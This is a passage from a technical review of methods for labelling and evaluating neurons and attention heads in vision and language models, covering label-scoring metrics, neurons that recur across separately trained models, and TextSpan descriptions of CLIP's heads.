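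A generator can also draw a broad concept too narrowly. Kopf and colleagues generated pictures for "ladybug", "pug" and every broader category above them, up to "entity". Pictures for the broader categories were no more varied than pictures for the narrow ones. If a generator draws mostly dogs when prompted with "animal", the label "animal" will get a high score on a neuron that responds only to dogs.

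A different score compares a label with its competitors instead of with ordinary photographs. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, introduced a labelling method that crops a neuron's top-activating images to the relevant region, averages their CLIP vectors and picks the closest label from a list. To test the labels, the team had Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw 40 pictures of every concept on the list. If aᵢ(k) is the average activation of neuron i on the pictures of concept k, the score of label k is

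φ(i, k) = (aᵢ(k) − minₜ aᵢ(t)) / (maxₜ aᵢ(t) − minₜ aᵢ(t))

where t runs over all concepts on the list. The best available label scores 1 and the worst scores 0. A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the label is good, only that nothing else on the list activated the neuron more.

The division can also make poor labels look good. In the last block of a ResNet-50, random labels from the Broden list scored 0.09 on average, and INVERT's labels scored 0.34. In the first block, random labels scored 0.51 and INVERT's scored 0.60. INVERT's labels scored higher in the first block but beat random labels by much less. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the listed concepts don't suit early neurons, so the concepts all produce similar activations and the formula stretches small differences over the full range from 0 to 1.

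The ranking of the methods also depended on the list of candidate labels. INVERT scored highest on four of five classifiers when the candidates were ImageNet's class names, but lowest of the three methods on all five when the list included many parts of objects, such as "mug handle". With the second list, SemanticLens scored highest on four of the five, possibly because it crops the pictures to the relevant part.

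### Harder comparisons

CoSy's control photographs are mostly unrelated to the label, so a label that is only roughly right can still score well. Suppose a neuron responds to golden retrievers and a method labels it "pembroke", another breed of dog. Pictures of pembrokes may activate the neuron only a little, but still more than nearly all photographs of furniture and vehicles do. Hoang and colleagues therefore use sibling concepts as controls. A language model lists other members of the same category and writes captions for them, and an image generator makes the pictures. The score is again the share of pairs in which the picture of the labelled concept has the higher activation, but pictures of pembrokes are now compared with pictures of golden retrievers.

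Testing a unit on sibling concepts reveals when its label names the wrong member of a category. But it doesn't reveal that a neuron labeled "snow" also responds to violins, because no list of things similar to snow would include a violin.

Most tests also cover only what activates a unit. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) also tested descriptions of what suppresses a neuron, for neurons in the macaque visual areas V1 and V4. For each neuron, the language model Gemini 3.0 Pro was given captions of the 15 images that should activate it most and the 15 that should activate it least, and it described both groups. An image generator then made new pictures from the descriptions. In V4, pictures made from the activating descriptions drove 96.1 per cent of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and pictures made from the suppressing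 descriptions drove 97.6 per cent below the 5th percentile.

In V1, which processes simpler features such as edges, the activating descriptions worked about as well, but the suppressing ones succeeded for only 56 per cent of neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that such features may be hard to put into words. The responses to the new pictures came from "digital twins", networks trained to predict each neuron's activity, rather than from monkeys, so any errors in the twins carry over to the test.

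### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all of these tests compare two lists of numbers for the same set of pictures. One list, a, holds the unit's activation on each picture. The other, c, records how well each picture fits the label, usually as 1 or 0. A formula called a metric turns a and c into a score. The researchers fitted 19 earlier studies into this scheme, including studies of language models, where the inputs are pieces of text.

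The studies use different metrics and inputs, and some score whole pictures while others score pixels or words. They take c from human annotators, another model or the prompts given to an image generator. The test should use different inputs from the ones that produced the label, since a label can fit the original inputs by accident.

Two of the simplest metrics treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active:

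recall = (pictures that fit the label and activate the unit) / (pictures that activate the unit)

precision = (pictures that fit the label and activate the unit) / (pictures that fit the label)

Some papers swap the terms "precision" and "recall" because they treat the unit as a detector that predicts the concept. This report treats the label as the predictor, so showing people a neuron's top-activating images and asking whether the label fits them measures only recall. Crowdworkers judged the labels of Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect this way. Tests with generated pictures measure something close to precision, because they check whether pictures that fit the label activate the unit.

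An invented example shows what each metric misses. In a collection of 1,000 images, 10 contain snow, and a neuron is active on exactly those 10. The label "winter" fits all 10, plus 10 snowless images of bare trees or frozen lakes. The label "snowman" fits only 5 of the snow images. In the table, IoU is the intersection over union, counted in whole images instead of pixels, and accuracy is the share of all images where either the label fits and the neuron is active, or the label doesn't fit and the neuron is inactive.

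| Label | Pictures that fit | Recall | Precision | IoU | Accuracy | AUC as in CoSy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| winter | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| snowman | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.71 |

(The AUC here counts a tie as half a win.)

Recall gives "winter" a perfect score, but it would give the same score to "picture", which fits all 1,000 images. Precision gives "snowman" a perfect score even though the label misses half of the images that activate the neuron. Accuracy is close to 1 for "snow", "winter" and "snowman" because the neuron is inactive on 990 of the 1,000 images. Even "unicorn", which fits none of them, would have an accuracy of 0.99. IoU and correlation are clearly higher for "snow" than for "winter" or "snowman".

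### Sanity checks for the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this reasoning into two tests that any metric should pass. Each test starts with a neuron that has a correct or well-fitting label and alters the list c, which should lower the metric's score. The Missing Labels Test changes each 1 in the list to 0 with a probability of one half, which simulates a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there are about twice as many 1s, which simulates a label that is too broad.

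The researchers counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used real neurons from vision and language models, and also simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The simulated concepts ranged from very common, in about half of the inputs, to very rare, in 1 of 10,000. To pass, a metric had to react in more than 90 per cent of cases in all versions of both tests. These are the results for some of the 18 metrics on real neurons:

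| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| AUC as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over many thresholds, also passed. However, cosine similarity became almost useless for picking out correct labels when the researchers added 1 to every activation in one network, which doesn't change what the neurons respond to. Correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts the average first.

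Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a neuron matches a concept perfectly and is active on a share γ of the pictures, removing half the concept's labels lowers accuracy by γ/2, and doubling them lowers it by γ. For a concept in 1 of 10,000 pictures, the drops are 0.00005 and 0.0001. IoU falls by 0.5 in both tests, however rare the concept is.

Errors in real labels are not random, so the researchers repeated the tests on ImageNet with broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The metrics that had passed with randomly corrupted labels passed again. Passing is only a minimum requirement, though, and cosine similarity is unreliable even though it passes.

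Both of CoSy's scores fail the Missing Labels Test, partly because CoSy uses generated pictures. For the label "snow", CoSy counts the 50 generated pictures as showing snow and all the control photographs as lacking it, though some of the photographs may show it. A metric that reacted strongly to such missing labels would give the correct label a lower score. CoSy's scores don't react strongly to them, so they also don't penalize a label that is too narrow.

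A label that names only one of a polysemantic neuron's meanings can still get a high AUC. Suppose a neuron labelled "snow" responds equally well to violins, and the controls are ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, 50 of which belong to the class "violin". Even if all 50 activated the neuron more than every generated picture of snow, they would lower the AUC by only 0.001. LINE's labels averaged an AUC of 0.95 on CoSy, which is therefore good evidence that the labelled concepts activate the neurons but weak evidence that little else does.

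Oikarinen and colleagues propose combining precision, measured with generated pictures, and recall, measured by having people or a model judge the inputs that activate the unit. A model could instead judge whether each picture, including the controls, fits the label. That removes the gap in c but makes the score depend on the model's judgement.

### Units with a known function

For most neurons nobody knows the correct label, so a disagreement between two metrics is hard to settle. Some researchers therefore use units whose function they already know. Oikarinen and colleagues cite FIND, a 2023 benchmark for methods that describe functions, as an earlier example of this approach. The output neurons of a classifier are another common choice.

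The researchers used such neurons to compare the metrics. They paired each neuron with every candidate label, scored all the pairs, and measured how consistently each metric ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. A perfect metric gets 1 and random guessing gets about 0. Correlation did best, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. F1 and IoU reached 0.81, CoSy's form of AUC 0.76, MAD 0.70 and recall 0.67.

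Precision failed the Missing Labels Test but reached 0.80 here, almost the same as F1. This may be because most wrong candidate labels for an output neuron name something unrelated, which are easy to reject using precision. Precision is weak only when a wrong label names part of the right concept. The researchers also caution that output neurons may differ systematically from neurons inside the network, so this ranking is less certain than the sanity-check results.

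### Predicting activations and predicting interventions

A good metric can fail because of how a test samples its inputs. Some studies of language models calculate the correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 inputs of each kind, correlation no longer passed the Extra Labels Test. To see why, suppose that snow appears in 1 per cent of a large picture collection and winter scenes without snow make up another 1 per cent. The 25 pictures that most activate a perfect snow neuron all show snow. In more than three quarters of samples, the 25 random pictures include no winter scene without snow, so the labels "winter" and "snow" get exactly the same score.

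This probably explains why Huang and colleagues, studying GPT-2 XL, found large errors in labels that GPT-4 had written and rated as highly accurate. The ratings relied on such a mixture. Huang and colleagues instead measured precision on newly generated sentences and recall on existing text, using a model to classify which sentences fitted the label. Precision was 64 per cent and recall about half, giving an F1 of about 0.56.

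Their other test, in which a neuron receives the activation it would have on a different prompt, asks a separate question. Write the model's output as

output = g(f(x), r(x))

where f(x) is the unit's activation on input x, r(x) stands for the activations of all other units in the layer, and g for everything the later layers do. A test of activations asks whether the label describes how f(x) depends on x. An intervention sets the unit to a chosen value z, leaves r(x) as it was, and asks whether the label describes how g(z, r(x)) changes with z.

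A neuron labelled "years" could have perfect precision and recall and still fail the intervention, for example if r(x) also contains the year. The lists a and c do not depend on g, so no metric calculated from them can detect this failure. Oikarinen and colleagues call this possibly the most significant limitation of their framework, and suggest that a unit may need one label for what activates it and another for how it affects the output.

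Tests on output neurons do not reveal this problem. The activation of a classifier's "tench" neuron is the model's score for tench, so a label that predicts the activation also predicts the model's output. For a neuron in an earlier layer, the output also depends on g, so a high score on CoSy or any of the 18 metrics is evidence only about which inputs the neuron responds to.

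## Units that recur in separately trained models

Networks start training from random weights, so two networks of the same design can end up with different units. A snow neuron found in only one network may be an accident of that training run, but similar neurons found in networks with different designs and tasks more likely come from something the networks share, such as their training images.

Early searches for such neurons gave mixed results. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) introduced ways to match each neuron in one network with one or more neurons in another. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) concluded that almost no single neurons learn similar representations in different networks. But *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that neurons in separately trained image networks align better than chance, even across architectures and training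 datasets. Both findings can be true if only a small minority of neurons have close counterparts in other networks.

### Matching activation maps

*Rosetta Neurons* searched for that minority in eight models. Three were GANs: BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL. The other five take pictures as input: a ResNet-50 classifier, two versions of DINO (a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer), MAE (which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures) and a ResNet-50 version of CLIP's image encoder. The search starts from one generator.

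1. Give the generator 1,600 random inputs. Keep the pictures it draws and the activation map of every unit.
2. Run these pictures through a second model and record its activation maps.
3. For each pair of units, one from each model, enlarge the smaller map to the size of the larger one and compute the correlation between them over all pictures and positions.
4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's K = 5 most correlated units.
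5. Repeat this with the other picture-reading models, and join the pairs that share a generator unit.
6. Match the generator with itself in the same way, and merge units that turn out to be near-duplicates.

The correlation in step 3 is Pearson's:

r(u, v) = (1/N) Σᵢ,ₓ (uᵢₓ − ū)(vᵢₓ − v̄) / (σᵤσᵥ)

Here uᵢₓ is the activation of unit u on picture i at position x, ū and σᵤ are its mean and standard deviation over the whole set, and N is the number of pictures times the number of positions. The formula ignores differences in scale, which is useful because activations in one model may be ten times larger than in another. A unit with activations of 0, 0, 1 and 3 at four positions correlates perfectly with one that has 0, 0, 10 and 30.

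Step 4, called mutual nearest-neighbour matching, keeps a pair of units only if each is among the other's five closest matches. A CLIP unit that is active on everything in the foreground may be among the five closest matches for dozens of generator units that respond to faces, paws or cups, but at most five of those units can be among its own closest matches, so most of these loose matches are dropped. However, the rule sets no minimum correlation, so the most highly correlated pair always passes, even between two networks with random weights. The number of matches therefore means little without an estimate of how many would arise by chance.

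Merging the duplicates usually left about 50 concepts. For pictures of the class "tench", these included skin tone and the angler's shirt.

### Putting names to the matches

The procedure produces a numbered set of matching activation maps but no text, so people name the concepts by looking at examples. As with top-activating images, the examples may fit more than one name. For instance, if a unit is active on red hats, the maps may not show whether it responds to the colour or the hat.

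Since one of the matched models is a generator, the team could generate pictures to find out what a matched unit responds to. They first recorded the activation map of the matched unit in another model, such as DINO, on a picture that activated it. Then they kept the generator's weights fixed and repeatedly adjusted its input z to produce a picture that gave the generator's matched unit a similar map. Starting from different random inputs yields pictures that share the activation map but can differ in everything else. For the unit active on hats, these pictures showed that the concept was "red color" rather than "hat".

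This is a better test than looking at more examples, but it can separate only things that the generator can draw separately. If the generator cannot draw a tench without an angler, the test cannot show which of the two a unit responds to.

### Reconstructing and editing pictures

The same search can use all the matched units together to reconstruct a given photograph, which is called inversion. Inversion usually adjusts z until the generated picture looks like the photograph according to a perceptual measure, which compares the two using a network's features. The team added a second goal, that the matched units should have similar activation maps, and tested it with StyleGAN-XL on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares pixels, rose from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels, or about 28 per cent less squared error. Structural similarity rose from 0.340 to 0.365, and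 LPIPS, a perceptual distance, fell from 0.48 to 0.46. Using only the matches with CLIP lowered LPIPS further, to 0.44, so adding more models did not improve every measure.

A StyleGAN2 trained only on cats also produced a cat in the same pose as a photographed dog, guided by the matched maps of shared units for features such as noses, ears and outlines. So the matched units together hold a good deal of information about the layout of a picture.

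To edit a generated picture, the team altered the activation maps and searched for an input that would produce the altered maps. Shifting all the maps to one side shifted the picture, and enlarging them zoomed in. Lowering one or two maps to their minimum value emptied the beer from a glass, reduced the water in a fountain or took the food off a plate. Raising the values of chosen units added a tongue to a dog or foam to an espresso.

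These edits change the generator's input, which also changes the other units in the layer, whereas an intervention on a single unit would hold the others fixed. The empty glass therefore shows that this unit is inactive when the generator draws a glass without beer, but not that the unit's activation caused the beer to appear. The team had also tried overwriting activations directly, as in GAN Dissection, but this produced visible flaws in the pictures from large, varied GANs.

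The method failed on diffusion models. The team suspected that the result of each denoising step depends more on the partly denoised picture than on any single unit, and that units therefore refine the picture instead of creating parts of it.

### Shared neurons in larger models

Three years later, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, avoided this obstacle by using diffusion models that remove all the noise in one step, which leaves a single activation map per neuron for each picture. The generators were transformers from the Pixel Mean Flow, Sana and Flux.2 families. The researchers matched neurons in these generators with neurons in models from the OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), DINOv2 and Pixio families. Pixio learns by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures. They used 50,000 generated pictures and a stricter rule,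 K = 1, which counts a pair only if each neuron is the other's closest match.

They repeated this for models of increasing size, from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, and counted the shared neurons each time. The counts followed a power law,

number of shared neurons = c × (number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. They found the same range in text-only language models with up to 30 billion parameters.

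An exponent below 1 means the number of shared neurons grows more slowly than the model. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has 10^0.6, or about 4, times as many shared ones. If a model with 50,000 neurons shared 2,000 of them (an invented figure), a model with 500,000 would share about 8,000. The shared fraction would fall from 4 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

Two controls tested for chance matches. In the first, untrained networks produced very few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with network size. In the second, the researchers shuffled one trained model's activations, so that the correlation compared different pictures and positions. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no systematic growth. Having more neurons to choose from therefore does not explain the growth in the main experiment.

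The matches depended somewhat on the choice of pictures. When the researchers matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2 on generated pictures, they found about 93 per cent as many matches as on real photographs. The two sets of matches had an intersection over union of about 0.8.

The exact form of the law is less certain than the growth. The fits are very close (R² of about 0.99), but the curves for vision models rest on three to five sizes each, and a line with two free parameters easily fits three points. The larger generators also come from different model families than the smaller ones, so size is not the only thing that changes along the curve. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, showed no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is its training, which constrains the network's intermediate layers in a way that DINOv2's did not.

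### An explanation from limited capacity

To explain the power law, Dravid and colleagues assume that a network has more features (patterns in the data worth detecting) to represent than it has neurons. A neuron that mostly carries one feature should have a counterpart in other networks, because that feature is useful to them too, but a neuron that mixes many features probably won't, since each network can mix them differently.

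Rank the features by importance, and let the importance of feature r be proportional to r^−β, with β above 1. Let sᵣ be how cleanly the best neuron for the feature isolates it, measured as the variance due to that feature divided by the variance due to everything else. The network is assumed to choose the values of sᵣ that

maximise Σᵣ r^−β log(1 + sᵣ), while keeping Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that cleaning up a badly mixed feature helps more than polishing one that is already clean. At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, which gives

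sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and sᵣ = 0 for the rest.

Adding up these values shows that the budget κN grows roughly as r₀^β, so r₀ and the number of features clean enough to match across models both grow roughly as N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.67.

Suppose the cutoff is r₀ = 1,000. The feature ranked 500th has an isolation of 2^1.67 − 1, or about 2.2. If two networks isolate a feature equally well, the expected correlation between their best neurons for it is s/(1 + s), or 0.69 in this case. With ten times as many neurons, the cutoff moves to about 4,000, the isolation of the same feature rises to about 31, and the expected correlation rises to 0.97. More features become clean enough to match, and those that already matched become cleaner. The features beyond the cutoff also grow in number, but they stay mixed.

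The power law alone is weak support for this account, because any exponent between 0 and 1 would fit some value of β. The prediction that shared neurons become more selective while the others do not is a better test. To check it in vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that most activated a neuron, with the active regions marked, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models, the proportion of neurons that passed rose with model size among shared neurons and fell among the others.

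They also tested how accurately GPT-5.4 had interpreted each neuron. Given ten new pictures, it had to pick out the five that activated the neuron, and it classified 79 per cent of the pictures correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing. The five correct pictures were the next most activating ones, and the other five came from the bottom half of the range, so a neuron with a second meaning at moderate activations could pass both tests. What counts as "a single feature" is also a matter of judgement, since a neuron active on cats and dogs has one meaning if the label is "mammals" and two if the labels are species. These problems affect the absolute percentages more than the comparison between shared and other neurons, unless second meanings at moderate strength are more common in one group.

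Researchers tested labels without the judge in a language model, Pythia-6.9B. They took two neurons from the same layer whose top-activating texts suggested the label "JavaScript". Only one of the neurons was shared with another model. They used each neuron to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. The shared neuron achieved an F1 of 0.98. The other achieved 0.09, barely above random selection at 0.06, and its top choices included PHP code. The label fitted the shared neuron much better, but this is only one pair of neurons.

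### What recurrence is evidence for

Other studies support the link between recurrence and selectivity. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, gave each neuron in four image networks an automatic interpretability score and measured its highest correlation with any neuron in another of the four. Neurons with higher scores tended to have higher correlations in all twelve comparisons, and the relationship was weaker in language models. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 models by reducing the similarities between pictures in each model to 50 dimensions, rather than by matching neurons. They then asked people what the highest-scoring pictures on each dimension had in common. People found no clear pattern in 78 per cent of the dimensions that recurred least, compared with 4 per cent of those that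 recurred most.

A unit that recurs in separately trained models is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, and it is a good candidate for a short label. Why it recurs is less clear. *Rosetta Neurons* suggests that different models learn some of the same visual concepts because those concepts are part of the natural world. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues instead that networks with little spare capacity must develop the same single-unit responses when the task is hard enough.

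A third possibility is that units match because the models share training data. Six of the eight models in *Rosetta Neurons* were trained on ImageNet. If ImageNet's tench photographs mostly show anglers, all six can learn the same association between fish and hands, and their units will match because of that quirk in the dataset. In one of the paper's examples, a StyleGAN-XL unit and its match in DINO were both active where a dog's tongue would normally be, although the dog's mouth hid it. Someone who labelled the pair "tongue" would be partly wrong about both units, and comparing the models would not reveal the mistake.

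The lack of a match is only weak evidence that a unit is unimportant. Networks may also share combinations of neurons that one-to-one matching cannot find. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for these combinations by training one sparse autoencoder on the activations of several vision models together. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned features.

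Recurrence also doesn't show that a model's output depends on a unit, because the matching uses only activations, not what later layers do with them. Mahner and colleagues measured how much each dimension contributes to a model's overall pattern of similarities and found almost no relation to how widely the dimension recurs (a rank correlation of 0.01). Their measure doesn't test effects on output either, but the result is a reason not to treat rarely shared dimensions as unimportant.

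There is some direct evidence from language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that 1 to 5 per cent of neurons recurred across five GPT-2 models trained from different random starts. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, then set recurring neurons to zero in small GPT-2 models. This made the models' predictions clearly worse, especially when the neurons were in the first layer, while zeroing non-recurring neurons had little effect. This suggests that recurring neurons matter more on average, but the comparison is hard to interpret. The paper describes removing all the non-recurring neurons, about 94 per cent of the total, but removing that many would almost certainly make a language model's predictions worse. The comparison group was probably a smaller sample, and without its size we can't tell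 how much more each recurring neuron contributes.

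## Text labels for CLIP's attention heads

Top-activating images and matched activation maps both start from the pictures a unit responds to. For CLIP's attention heads, Gandelsman and colleagues started from what a head adds to the image vector and looked for the sentences that this addition moves a picture towards. Their labels are therefore claims about what a head contributes to the vector rather than what activates it.

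### From one vector to a sum of terms

CLIP's image encoder multiplies the final value of the class token by a learned matrix P to get the image vector v. Because every layer adds its result to the running sum,

v = P z₀ + Σₗ P aₗ + Σₗ P mₗ

where z₀ is the class token's starting value, aₗ is what the attention heads of layer l add to the class token, and mₗ is what the neurons of that layer add. The attention terms split further, by head h and position i. With α for the attention weight, x for the position's content and W for the head's matrix,

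P aₗ = Σₕ Σᵢ cₗₕᵢ, with cₗₕᵢ = αₗₕᵢ P Wₗₕ xₗᵢ

Summing c over all positions gives one head's contribution, and summing it over all layers and heads gives one position's contribution. ViT-L-14, the model with the "counting" head, has 24 layers of 16 heads and splits each picture into 256 patches. The class token brings the number of positions to 257, so there are 24 × 16 × 257 attention terms, or nearly 99,000.

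Each term can be compared with a caption because CLIP's score starts from a dot product. If t is the caption's vector, scaled to length 1, and v is the image's vector, then t · v is the sum of t · c over every term c, plus the dot products of t with the neurons' contributions and the starting value. A head whose contribution has a dot product of 0.03 with the vector for "a photo of snow" adds 0.03 to that sum. CLIP then divides by the length of v, which does not change which caption scores highest because the length is the same for every caption.

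Before applying P, the encoder rescales the class token by a factor that depends on the whole running sum. The researchers record this factor for each picture and treat it as a constant, which makes the terms add up exactly. Removing a large term and letting the encoder recompute the factor would slightly change all the other terms.

A dot product can be computed even for sentences that have nothing to do with the head. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, note that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy clearly separate parts of the shared space, so the size of a single dot product is hard to interpret. The labelling method relies on how the dot product changes from picture to picture, which is more informative.

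### The layers that write to the output

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation to find out which terms matter. They replaced a term with its average over ImageNet's validation images, which removed its information about the particular image, and measured how often CLIP still chose the right class.

When they did this to the direct effects of all the neurons in ViT-L-14 at once, accuracy fell only from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent. It fell from 70.22 to 67.04 per cent in the smaller ViT-B-16 and from 77.95 to 76.30 per cent in the larger ViT-H-14. They then replaced the attention terms layer by layer, starting with the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four layers, where it collapsed. They therefore labelled only the heads in those four layers, which in ViT-L-14 are 64 of the 384 heads.

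The neurons still affect the output indirectly, through later attention layers. The experiment changed only what the neurons add directly to the final vector, and those layers still received the neurons' normal output. If a neuron in layer 10 detects snow and a head in layer 22 copies that information to the class token, the decomposition attributes the effect to the head. The same group later traced the neurons' effects through heads to the output.

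### Choosing sentences with TextSpan

TextSpan, the group's labelling algorithm, looks for a short list of sentences that accounts for most of the variation in a head's output. For a set of sentences T and K pictures, the explained variance is

V(T) = (1/K) Σₖ ‖Proj_T(cₖ − c̄)‖²

where cₖ is the head's contribution on picture k, c̄ is its average, and Proj_T keeps only the part of a vector that combinations of the sentence vectors in T can produce. Trying every possible list is out of the question, since a pool of 3,498 sentences contains more than four quadrillion sets of five. TextSpan instead picks one sentence at a time.

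1. Record the head's contribution on every picture.
2. Encode every sentence in the pool with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of each vector that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
3. For each sentence, compute the dot product with the head's contribution on every picture. Choose the sentence whose dot products have the highest variance.
4. Remove the chosen direction from all the contributions and from all the remaining sentence vectors.
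5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is long enough.

In an invented example, a head has two-dimensional outputs. Its outputs on four pictures, with the average subtracted, are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pool contains "round" with the vector (1, 0), "red" with (0, 1) and "ball" with (0.8, 0.6). The dot products with "round" are 2, −2, 0 and 0, so their variance is (4 + 4)/4 = 2. The variance for "red" is 0.5. The dot products with "ball" are 1.6, −1.6, 0.6 and −0.6, with a variance of 1.46. TextSpan chooses "round" because it has the largest variance.

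Step 4 then removes the first coordinate everywhere. The outputs become (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), "red" stays at (0, 1), and "ball" shrinks to (0, 0.6). "Red" still has a variance of 0.5, but "ball" has fallen from 1.46 to 0.18 because most of its variance came from roundness. So "red" is picked second, and the two sentences together explain all of the variance.

The variance does not depend on sign, so moving one picture towards "round" counts the same as moving another away from it. Each sentence on a head's list therefore names an axis along which the head's output varies. A head with "Image with a red color" on its list may move pictures away from that sentence as much as towards it.

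To test whether the lists capture what the heads contribute, the team replaced each head's output in the last four layers of ViT-L-14 with its projection onto the head's own sentences, and replaced everything else with averages. With 60 sentences per head, accuracy was 72.77 per cent, close to the original 75.25.

That number is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any 60 sentences that differ enough from each other will cover most of the space in which a head's output varies, whatever they say. A head in ViT-L-14 computes its result in 64 dimensions before spreading it over the 1,024 dimensions of the running sum, so its output varies in at most about 64 directions. Comparing pools of equal size is a better test. At every list length from 10 to 60, the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors, so the wording carries some information about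 the heads.

### What the lists look like

These are some of the sentences that TextSpan chose for heads of ViT-L-14, with layers and heads counted from zero:

| Head | Researchers' name | Some of the top five sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "A sphere" |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colors | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
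| Layer 21, head 11 | Geo-locations | "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| Layer 22, head 7 | – | "Serene winter wonderland", "Crisp autumn leaves", "Posed shot" |
| Layer 21, head 6 | – | "thrilling motorsport race", "Urban street fashion", "An image of a Animal Trainer" |

The shape and letter heads have very clear themes. Head 7 of layer 22 seems to track the seasons, although "Posed shot" on its list doesn't fit. The list for head 6 of layer 21 has no obvious common theme. Some heads fall in between, such as head 11 of layer 23, whose list starts with the letters N and J but also includes "Serendipitous discovery" and "A fin". Roles also overlap, since at least four of the 64 heads have lists made up mostly of colours.

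If a head specialises in one property, pictures that share that property should get similar contributions from it. The researchers used this for image search, ranking pictures by the dot product of one head's contributions instead of the whole image vectors. For example, a colour head returned pictures of black-and-white objects, and a counting head returned pictures with two objects. These are a few chosen examples without a score, but they don't depend on the sentence pool.

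The decomposition by position can be tested by using it to outline objects. The dot product of each position's contribution with the embedding of a caption such as "An image of a {class}", where {class} is the object's name, gives a heatmap, and a threshold turns the heatmap into an outline. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines, this method classified 75.2 per cent of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3 per cent for the best of six earlier heatmap methods. Its mean intersection over union was 54.5 per cent, compared with 47.5 per cent for the best of the others.

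This result supports the split into positions, but it doesn't use the head labels. Combining the splits by position and by head lets us examine a label more closely. On a picture with the Eiffel Tower, the strongest sentence for head 13 of layer 22 was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the tower contributed most to it. However, a position in layer 22 doesn't correspond exactly to a region of the picture, because 22 layers of attention have already moved information between positions.

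### Removing the heads for places

The main test of the head labels used Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. CLIP has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the background often causes errors. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists, wrote down a role for each head by hand, and mean-ablated the direct contributions of every head they had marked as "geolocation" or "image-location". For ViT-L-14, the accuracy in per cent changed as follows:

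| Picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2 | 77.8 |
| Landbird on water | 47.7 | 72.9 |
| Landbird on land | 94.8 | 94.9 |

Removing these heads raised worst-group accuracy from 48 to 73 per cent and barely changed accuracy on the matching backgrounds. This would be expected if the removed heads carried information about the background and the remaining ones carried information about the bird.

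As a control, the team removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result, which makes the control demanding. For ViT-L-14, the best random draw reached 57.7 per cent, a gain of 10 points, compared with 25 for removing the chosen heads. Removing the chosen heads helped the other two models less. It raised ViT-B-16 from 45.6 to 57.5 per cent, compared with 52.3 for the best random draw, and ViT-H-14 from 37.2 to 43.3, compared with 37.0. Both models also became worse at recognising waterbirds on water, by 5.6 and 7.5 points, presumably because the water had been helping.

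Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, repeated the procedure and got a smaller effect for ViT-L-14, a rise from 44.5 to 61.8 per cent. They also tried CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs with unusual backgrounds, such as polar bears away from snow. On these photographs, removing the place heads lowered accuracy in all three models by 1.3 to 3.6 points. This may be because, with 45 kinds of animal to choose from, information about the surroundings helps more often than it misleads.

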